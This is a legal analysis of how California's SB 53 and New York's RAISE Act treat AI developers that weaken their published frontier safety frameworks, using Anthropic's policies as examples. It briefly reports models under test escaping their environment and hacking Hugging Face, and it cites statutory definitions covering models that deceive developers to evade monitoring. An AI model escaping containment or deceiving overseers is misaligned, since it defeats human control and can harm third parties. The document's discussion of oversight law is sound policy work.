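# Liability for Weakening a Published AI Safety Framework under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

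## What the two laws require of a safety framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Both laws use the term "frontier AI framework" for this document, in which the company describes how it looks for catastrophic dangers in its most powerful models and how it limits them. The major developers were publishing such frameworks voluntarily before either law existed. The two legislatures made the practice mandatory but left most of the content to the companies, which can later change it without anyone's approval.

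Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, outside experts will test the new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A year later the developer deletes the promise, posts the new version on its website with the explanation that the outside tests had become too slow, and releases a model that no outsider has tested. Can the state still penalise the developer, and if so for what? The developer hid nothing, but both laws let the state fine a developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and that power would have little effect if a developer could always edit the framework first.

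Neither law specifically prohibits weakening a framework. A penalty must be based on one of four grounds, which are worded almost the same way in both laws.

### Who must have a framework

A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad set of data and suited to many different tasks. It counts as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. These definitions appear almost word for word in both AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the Californian act, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act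 its present text. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that when SB 53 passed, outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold but expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon.

Only large frontier developers, those that meet the revenue test, must have a framework, and only they face the civil penalties. Smaller frontier developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk either, but neither law's penalty section applies to them.

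Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the danger must be that a frontier model plays a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. A promise about copyright or offensive output is hard to fit within this definition, so deleting one from a framework should raise no issue under either act.

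### What the framework must cover

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten matters, and the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the matching section of the RAISE Act, repeats them with hardly a change. In brief, the developer must describe how it goes about:

1. building national, international and industry standards into its framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
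3. applying safeguards in the light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering or theft;
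8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running its internal governance so that these processes happen in practice;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

No item on the list sets a minimum level of protection. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods a company must adopt, but the company must follow whatever it lays out. An earlier version of the bill would have required third-party audits for some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before final passage. SB 53's lighter approach came out of the rethink that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill criticized for creating new liability for harms that AI causes.

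A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", a term that neither framework section defines, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The publication rule does not require an official to approve the change, and it does not bar changes that weaken the framework. The developer therefore has a revision right, meaning that it can change its own commitments without permission. A published weakening occurs when the developer uses that right to remove or loosen a commitment and publishes the modified framework and a justification on time.

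A developer can, however, limit its own power to change its framework. The framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, and the developer must follow the framework, including that amendment procedure. If a framework requires a board vote for every change, a change made without one departs from the framework, even if the developer publishes it promptly.

### The four grounds for a penalty

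California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) contain the same four grounds.

The state can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document. These documents include the framework, any materially modified framework with its justification, and the transparency report that accompanies each new frontier model. In the transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It must also send a state agency regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. Because the documents must be compliant, the state can sue over their contents as well as missed deadlines. It can sue over a modified framework without a justification and, on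 a natural reading, over a framework that leaves out one of the ten matters. The company in the example would owe a penalty if it published its deletion on the forty-fifth day or gave no reason. It would also have to disclose in its next transparency report how far outsiders took part in the assessments. Developers may redact documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character and justification of the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

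The statement rule bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or the developer's management of that risk. It also bans such statements about a large developer's implementation of its framework or compliance with it. If the example company's chief executive kept telling reporters that outsiders test every model, the state could consider a claim under this rule. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception applies to nothing else on the list.

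A failure to report a critical safety incident is the ground with the least connection to revision, because the duty comes from the statute and no rewrite of a framework can loosen it. It is also narrow. An incident qualifies in four cases:

- unauthorised access to model weights results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
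- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered no reporting duty under SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin's account is journalism, not a legal ruling, and a lawyer might still dispute whether the deception case applies. But the injury and damage thresholds alone explain why a serious break-in can fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

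The last ground is a company's failure to comply with its own framework. The state does not have to prove that anyone made a false statement. Suppose that a year earlier, while its promise of outside testing still stands, the example company skips the tests for one model and admits this in the model's transparency report. The company has breached its compliance duty, even though its documents are all accurate and on time and nobody has been harmed. Good faith is no defence under the text, although a court might consider it when judging the severity of the violation and setting the penalty. This ground is easy to overlook. Singer and Phillips-Robins omit it from their paragraph on enforcement, which mentions reporting failures and false statements, even though they note elsewhere in the same piece that a company must follow its framework.

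In the original example, the company deleted the promise to test from the framework on its website before it released the untested model. It published the new version on time, gave a reason for the change, did not lie, and had no reportable incident. Whether any liability remains depends on details that the list of grounds does not settle, starting with whether the old promise still governed any of the company's conduct.

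### Enforcers, penalties and dates

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading companies it is a far smaller share. The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court would count violations. Neither law defines a violation, so releasing ten models without a promised test might count as ten violations or as one.

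Both penalty sections provide for money and nothing else. They give the Attorney General no express power to have a deleted commitment restored.

New York also has an administrative enforcer, a new office within its Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer must file a statement with the office disclosing its ownership and contacts. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected, and it can make rules under the act. California's equivalent, the Office of Emergency Services, receives incident reports and risk summaries but imposes no fines under SB 53.

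To prove non-compliance, a state lawyer needs evidence of what happened inside the company. SB 53 helps by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they have reasonable cause to believe the act was violated and report it to the Attorney General. This covers reports that the company breached its compliance duty. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

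Each act leaves other legal duties in place, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has already relied on them. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a provision on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53's penalty section, although the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court appears to have interpreted the penalty section of either law.

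SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and the amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White of Wiley, *The RAISE Act*, 2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only SB 53 governs a weakening that a developer made and acted on during 2026. No federal statute or court order appears to have displaced either law by early December 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the efforts to displace such laws consist of an executive order, a framework and a statement that an agency has proposed.

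### Where the two texts differ

The 30-day publication rule, the statement rule and the good-faith exception are the same in both states. The differences that bear on a developer's freedom to revise, or on the state's power to respond, are these:

| Point | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework does for each of the ten matters | "describes how" the developer "approaches" it | "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it |
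| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the state office accepts |
| Repeat violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million each after the first |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief |
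| Conflict with a federal contract | The act gives way where the conflict is strict | No such clause |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

The first row matters most. Suppose the example company, instead of deleting its promise, replaced it with a sentence saying that it involves outside experts where it judges this useful. The company could defend that sentence in California as a compliant entry on outside testing, because it describes an approach. New York's Attorney General would have a stronger argument against it, because it gives no detail about how the company handles outside testing: which models the experts see, at what stage, and what happens if they object. "Handles" also refers more firmly than "approaches" to what the company does now, rather than to its attitude.

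New York's wording limits vagueness far more than it limits weakness. A framework that explains over several pages that the company's own staff do all the testing is detailed, but it may be much less protective than the one it replaced. A company that uses no outsiders at all, however, has arguably not described how it handles "using third parties". The same argument can be made in California, though the wording there gives it less support.

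Morrison Foerster's comparison describes the frameworks that the two laws require as "identical". The lists of ten matters are the same apart from a hyphen, but the phrases that introduce them differ. The New York legislature added "in detail" to a sentence that otherwise closely follows California's, so the addition is hard to treat as an accident. A court could still find the difference small, because the amendment brought New York's act closer to California's. A company that keeps one framework for both states would be unwise to rely on a court doing so. If it rewrote its commitments loosely during 2026, it may need to restore the detail by 1 January 2027, even if its practices don't change.

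## Identifying the framework and checking how it was changed

A large AI developer may publish several safety documents on its website, but the compliance duty covers only its frontier AI framework. Anyone judging a published weakening should therefore first identify which document the developer changed.

### Which document the law binds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two documents that could count as its framework. It published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls this the first framework of its kind from any AI company. On 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained how it would comply with the law in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance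 Plan* (2025) described it as the first major AI company to do so. Anthropic designated the second document as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" and kept the first as a voluntary policy.

The current version of that older document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. A footnote in it confirms the split. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the policy and deals with statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in "separate compliance frameworks". The two documents also cover different risks. The capability thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. According to the summary of its commitments that Anthropic updated in July 2026, the Frontier Compliance Framework also covers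 cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation.

If Anthropic deletes a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy, it has not, on the face of it, modified its frontier AI framework, so the publication rule does not apply. Nor does Anthropic breach the compliance duty if it later does what the promise forbade. In its December 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the new law ensured that companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That fairly describes the law's effect on the Frontier Compliance Framework, but not on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote two months later. Anthropic published the rewrite and its reasons, but SB 53 probably did not require it to do either.

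A state lawyer has two ways to bring a voluntary policy back within the compliance duty. One is to show that the statutory framework relies on it. If the framework describes the company's tests only by referring to the voluntary policy, the company must follow the policy to comply with the framework, and weakening the policy changes what the framework requires.

The state's other option is to argue that the voluntary policy is itself a frontier AI framework, whatever the company calls it. SB 53 defines the term by content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a policy on biological weapons seems to fit. But the company has the stronger argument. The act requires a large developer to write and follow "a" framework that covers ten listed matters, and a company that has published one has met that duty. Counting every other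 safety policy as a framework would also give companies a strong reason to stop publishing voluntary ones. The state's argument is more plausible if the designated document leaves out some of the ten matters and the voluntary policy covers them.

Statements in a voluntary policy can still fall under the statement rule, which covers what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk in any document.

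OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI need the same check, because a company's best-known safety document may not be the one that binds it. While SB 53 was still a bill, Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* named OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples of what companies were already doing voluntarily. Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework also predate the act. The titles do not show which document each company later designated, even though Meta's matches the statutory term. Any of the four could have adopted its existing policy as the statutory framework or written a separate compliance document, as Anthropic did. Only the company's own designation or conduct can show which it did.

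The developer's transparency reports are the most useful evidence of its conduct, because their summaries of risk assessments should show which document its staff were applying. If a company designates one document but its reports keep citing another, the state has a better argument that both bind the company. If a company has designated nothing, the state can treat whichever document covers the ten matters as the framework, or allege that the company has failed to publish one.

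An observer also needs dated copies, because neither act requires a developer to keep superseded versions online. Anthropic chooses to do so for its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a list going back to version 1.0 and marked-up comparisons for several versions. Anthropic did not mention harmful manipulation when it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but included it in the July 2026 summary. It may have added the subject to the framework in between or just written a fuller summary, and only a comparison of the framework's text at the two dates would show which.

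### Whether the change is a material modification

The publication rule applies only to a "material modification", and the usual guides to a statute's meaning don't help much in interpreting this phrase. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis that legislators received shortly before the bill passed, repeats the rule almost word for word without defining the phrase. So does a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't explain it, and the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) repeats it without explanation when describing the New York act.

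Some summaries omit the qualifier "material". Singer and Phillips-Robins write that a company must publish whenever it "alters" its framework, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide, refers to "any changes". A cautious company might choose to publish every change, but it is hard to read the act as requiring this, because the word "material" would then be redundant.

The same section of each act gives some guidance, because it treats changes to models and changes to frameworks differently. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, and its framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed that much. Neither act gives developers the same role in deciding when a framework has materially changed. A developer can write its own definition of "material" into its framework, but nothing in either act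 makes that definition binding on an Attorney General. The definition could still bind the developer, because a developer that promises to publish every change, however small, has to keep that promise under the compliance duty.

A court would probably also consider what "material" means in other disclosure laws. In American securities law, since the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Assembly committee described transparency as SB 53's way of securing safety and accountability, so the equivalent reader under SB 53 is an official, researcher or member of the public who uses the framework to judge how the company manages catastrophic risk. On this test, a modification is material if such a reader would think it important,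 usually because it changes what the developer must do, when it must do it, or who decides. A change that strengthens the framework can also be material.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a long public record of changes. The policy does not seem to be the statutory framework, and if it isn't, none of those changes triggered the publication rule. Some also predate SB 53. They are still useful examples for asking what would follow if a developer made the same edit to a document the law covers.

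A raised capability threshold should almost always qualify. The threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger protection, so moving it changes when that protection applies. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. Under the revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That may be correct, but a reader of the framework would still want to know that a large speed-up in research would not by itself trigger the promised measures.

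Removing a safeguard should usually count as a material change too, even if the edit is short. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against insiders who were either sophisticated or under pressure from a state. The standard had previously expressly excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing the model. That argument, if sound, is a good justification for the change, but it doesn't show that the change was immaterial. The edit removed a class of possible thieves from the standard, and protection of model weights is one of the ten matters that a framework must cover.

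Turning a duty into an aim is the most important kind of weakening for the compliance duty, even though it may not immediately change what the developer does. Suppose the company in the earlier example replaces "outside experts will test each model" with "we aim to have outside experts test each model". A release without outside tests would have breached the original commitment, but would almost never breach the new one. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite made this kind of change. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one turns much of this into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but cannot promise to follow alone. A modification that removes most of a commitment's legal force should count as material even if it changes only one word.

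An exception for competitors' conduct allows a developer to relax a commitment if its rivals are less careful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The better view is that a developer materially modifies its framework when it adds such an exception, although it might argue that nothing changes until a competitor's conduct triggers the exception. Using the exception later does not change the framework's text, so the developer makes no modification then and owes no justification. If adding the exception were not a material modification either, the developer could relax its commitments without the publication rule ever applying.

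Clarifications are the hardest changes to classify. Correcting a typing error or renumbering a section is plainly immaterial, but a developer can also "clarify" an ambiguous commitment by choosing the less demanding reading. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research because readers had taken the phrase about doubling the rate of progress to mean either that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning. The second could have been met well earlier because, as Anthropic notes in the policy, doubling the input of research need not double progress. On its website Anthropic described the update as minor and wrote that it did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog it called the changes mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that this one involved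 "some substantive changes". A sensible rule would treat a clarification as material if it rules out a reasonable reading that was more protective.

A framework can also change substantially through a series of small edits. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a developer made five edits to a statutory framework, each too slight to be material, an Attorney General might compare the first text with the last and argue that together the edits form one material modification. The argument would be strongest if internal documents showed that the company had planned the edits together. Neither act has a rule on whether edits can be combined in this way.

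A developer can also weaken a framework without editing it if the details are in another document. For example, a framework might promise safeguards "as described in our security standard", and the developer might then loosen that standard. The state would argue that the standard is part of the framework, and the developer would argue that the framework linked to it only for information. The state's argument is stronger if the framework would fail to describe one of the ten matters without the standard.

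New York may settle some of these questions before a court does. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, while the California agency has no equivalent power under SB 53. In California, companies and the Attorney General will have to argue from the text. A company unsure whether a change is material loses little by treating it as material, since it only has to post the new version and a reason for the change. Wrongly treating a material change as immaterial could cost it up to $1 million.

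### Whether the developer published the change properly

A developer that materially modifies its framework must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the modified framework and a justification. Neither state's framework section defines these words. In both states, the original duty to publish the framework refers to the developer's website, but the rule on modifications does not. The modified framework must still be on the website because it remains the developer's frontier AI framework. A developer could argue, however, that the justification can appear elsewhere, such as in a post on another platform. The justification would still have to be conspicuous, and the obvious test is whether a person who looks up the framework would learn that it has changed and why.

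A developer that silently replaces the file at the same web address, and puts its reasons on a page that nothing links to, should fail this test. A changelog at the back of the document is a closer case. The changelog in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fills the last four of 21 pages, but the table of contents lists it, and Anthropic also describes most changes on a separate web page. A company that did all of this for its statutory framework should pass.

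The 30 days start when the developer "makes" the modification, which may not be when it announces it. If the board approves a change on 1 March and it takes effect at once, the developer has until 31 March. The start date is less clear if the board approves a change in March that takes effect in June, or if staff start following the new text before anyone has formally approved it. A state lawyer would look for the earliest date on which the company treated the change as settled. Which version the company had to follow during those 30 days is a separate question.

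The acts do not list what a justification must contain. Under the redaction rule a few lines later, a developer must describe both the "character" and the justification of a redaction, but a developer that modifies its framework must give only a justification. A developer could fairly argue that it therefore has no duty to publish a marked-up comparison or describe what changed. But the justification has to be for "that modification", and it is hard to see how a company can justify a change without identifying it. For example, "We have completed our annual review" explains why the company looked at the document but not why it dropped outside tests.

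Anthropic's changelog shows the range of explanations a company might offer. In its May 2025 entry on insiders, Anthropic gave a paragraph of reasoning about which dangers depend on theft and which do not. In a May 2026 entry, it explained a new threshold for biological and chemical weapons in a single clause, saying the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". For the complete rewrite of February 2026, the changelog only links to a separate post. If these were entries for a statutory framework, the paragraph on insiders would clearly be enough, and the link probably would be too, provided the post dealt with the commitments the company had removed. The single clause is doubtful because Anthropic claims an improvement there without explaining what was wrong with the old threshold or in which direction the new one moved.

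However, nothing in the publication rule allows the state to reject a weak reason as inadequate. A developer can write, for example, that outside testing had become too slow or too expensive. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. If the stated reason is untrue, the issue is honesty rather than publication, and the statement rule may apply.

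The redaction rule covers every document that a developer publishes to comply with the section, including a modified framework and its justification. Redactions could make a weakening hard to see. If a developer relaxed the controls on access to its model weights and redacted both the old and the new controls on cybersecurity grounds, readers might learn that it had changed its security measures for "operational reasons" but not whether security had improved. The developer may still redact only on the permitted grounds, which do not include embarrassment. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the state could compare the full versions in an investigation, but outside observers have no right to see them.

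A developer might redact a passage that used to be public without changing the underlying commitment. This is probably not a modification of the framework, because the developer's obligations stay the same. The developer must still satisfy the redaction rule, and anyone who saved the earlier version can read the passage there.

Neither text requires a developer to give advance notice of a change, get anyone's consent to it, prove that the risk has not risen, or send the modified framework to a state agency. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their own commitments, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The same problem applies to modifications, because the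 state may have no reason to look for a change that a company never publishes.

There is a serious argument for leaving developers this much freedom. Knowledge of AI risks changes quickly, and a company that needed permission to revise its framework might be stuck with tests that no longer measure anything useful. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, has urged Congress to adopt a similar law that avoids locking in particular technical approaches. GovAI's analysts, writing about the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points apply to the publication rule, which lets a company drop an inconvenient commitment as easily as it corrects a bad one. Stelling and colleagues found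 that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and argued that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish change logs and reasons. The two acts now require developers to publish their reasons, but a change log is optional unless the developer's own framework promises one.

### Whether the developer followed its own amendment procedure

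The duty to comply with the framework includes following its procedures for revisiting and updating it. A developer that changes its framework without following those procedures can therefore be in breach, even if it publishes the change on time with a candid justification. How much this adds to developers' obligations depends on what they write in their amendment clauses.

Section 4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a fairly strict clause on changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes, which must then be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The LTBT is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date"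 and to record the differences in the changelog. The clause belongs to the voluntary policy, so breaching it would not in itself violate SB 53. But suppose a developer had the same words in its statutory framework.

The chief executive now deletes the promise of outside testing on her own authority, and the company publishes the new text with a justification ten days later. The company has obeyed the statute's publication rule, which allows 30 days, but it has broken its own framework twice, because the board never approved the change and the company published it after it took effect. A developer that has promised to publish by the effective date must meet that shorter deadline.

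The company could reply that the amendment clause only describes its usual practice, but this is a weak answer because the acts require a developer to "implement" and "comply with" what it has described. It could also argue that the new version had already replaced the old amendment clause, but that can't be right, since the old clause governed its own replacement. A more practical reply is that the breach was only a formality because the board would have approved the change anyway. A court might well accept this as a reason for a small penalty, though it would carry less weight if the evidence suggested that the chief executive avoided the board because she expected it to refuse.

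The argument also has clear limits. An amendment procedure protects a commitment against hasty or unauthorised changes, but it does little to stop a board that wants to weaken the framework. The board can approve the change, or it can first amend the amendment clause, following the proper procedure, so that the chief executive may make later changes alone. A single phone call might satisfy the requirement to consult the trust. The state would also need internal evidence, such as board minutes or a report from an employee. Anthropic's policy would help here, since it provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures.

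The same policy also has a clause on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document setting out Anthropic's goals for reducing risk. Anthropic writes that the Roadmap may change, but that it will "strive to avoid situations where we revise the goals in a less ambitious direction" merely because it cannot achieve them. Unlike either act, this clause limits the reasons for a weakening. As a legal duty, though, it is much weaker than the clause on board approval, because "strive" requires only effort. A state lawyer would have to prove why the company lowered a goal, and that it had not tried to avoid doing so.

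The clause would have more effect in combination with the publication rule. If a developer with this wording in its statutory framework misses a goal and lowers it, the developer must publish a justification. A justification that says the developer could not reach the goal is evidence that it did what it promised to strive to avoid. If the developer gives another reason, but internal messages show that inability was the real one, it could be liable under the statement rule instead.

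Companies can also bypass an amendment procedure by changing their practices without changing the document. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, it reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in one of its tests of autonomous ability. It conceded that, because the policy was ambiguous, this might also have required a change to the policy itself. It believed the new test was better, and it removed the ambiguity in the next version of the policy. Under a statutory framework, better testing would not automatically excuse the company. If the framework specified the old tasks, using others would breach it unless the company had first amended the text as the framework prescribed.

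This ground of liability is difficult because a developer writes its own amendment procedure, and a careful procedure gives it more ways to be in breach. A company that wants to keep its freedom can write that it reviews the framework annually and updates it as appropriate, which adds almost nothing to what the statute already requires. Many frameworks were already vague about authority before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median company achieved 20 per cent on risk governance. They found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles updates, which gives the state's Attorney General an argument against a one-line clause. The argument is harder in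 California, because a one-line clause does describe an approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among California's early choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

If a developer has a precise procedure and ignores it, the state may be able to claim more than a penalty for the procedural lapse. It could argue that the unauthorised amendment never took effect, so the company still had to keep its old promise of outside testing when it released the untested model.

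## Which version of the framework the developer had to obey

Whenever a developer weakens its framework, the question arises of which version it had to obey on the day it acted. The argument that an unauthorised amendment never took effect is one form of this question. Neither act directly specifies the version. Both penalty sections apply to a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", without adding "as published" or "as it stood at the time". Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". One reason is doubt about which version governs. That doubt matters most in the weeks around a release, when a company has the strongest motive to change a commitment.

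### Why the date of the conduct matters

Whether a developer complied with its framework depends on the version in force when it acted. If the framework requires an outside test before release and the developer releases an untested model on 10 March, the breach is complete that day. Deleting the requirement on 15 March changes only what the developer must do from then on. Similarly, a driver who speeds on Monday still owes the fine if the city raises the limit on Tuesday.

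The wording of the acts fits this view. The transparency report must summarise the risk assessments the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework, and the developer can only write that summary by reference to the text in force by the release date. The publication rule in California's framework section and in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act also does not excuse anything the developer did before a change.

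The phrase "its own frontier AI framework" could mean the version a developer has when the Attorney General sues, which would excuse the developer for breaking a promise it had since removed. That reading is hard to defend, because a company that heard of an investigation could then end it by editing a web page. Backdating a new version would not help either. Both acts define a framework as "documented" protocols, and a developer that writes a version on 15 March and marks it "effective 1 March" still had no such text on 10 March.

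The wording of a commitment determines when a developer can breach it. A company that promises to test a model "before release" cannot break that promise until it releases the model, so it can withdraw the promise up to that moment. If it instead promises to start outside testing when training ends, it can break that promise weeks before release, and a later revision would not cure the breach.

The two sides may also disagree about when the release happened. The acts use "deploy", which *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, the RAISE Act's definitions section, defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Suppose a company gives ten paying customers access on 25 February, drops its promise on 1 March and opens the model to everyone on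 10 March. If its framework uses "release" to mean deployment as the statute defines it, the company breached the promise on 25 February, before the revision. If the framework defines release as general availability, the revision came first and there was no breach.

Other commitments last as long as a model is in use. A promise to monitor released models for misuse binds the developer every day until it withdraws the promise. Each act requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", so a revised framework covers older models too. The old promise no longer covers models released under it unless the framework has a transitional clause that preserves it for them. The developer remains liable for any failure to monitor before the change, but not for stopping afterwards.

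A harder case is a commitment that has been triggered but is not yet due. Suppose version 1 requires stronger security within 60 days after a model crosses a danger threshold. A model crosses it on 20 February 2027, so the deadline is 21 April, but the developer deletes the requirement on 1 March. The state could argue that the duty was already fixed, just as a debt exists before payment is due. The developer can answer that both acts penalise a failure to comply, and that it always did what its framework required at the time. The developer probably has the better argument. If so, a developer can use its right to revise the framework to drop a safeguard just after a model has become dangerous enough to need it.

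### The 30 days between adopting a change and publishing it

A developer has 30 days to publish a material modification, so the framework its staff follow may differ from the one on its website during that period. The acts don't specify which version governs in that case, and no court appears to have considered the question.

On the adopted-text reading, a new version governs as soon as the developer adopts it. This reading rests mainly on the definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which does not mention publication. A protocol that the board has approved and staff have received is documented even if outsiders cannot see it. Under the modification provision, a developer "makes" a modification and then publishes "the modified frontier AI framework", which suggests that the new text is already a frontier AI framework before publication. The penalty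 sections also refer to the developer's "own" framework rather than its published one.

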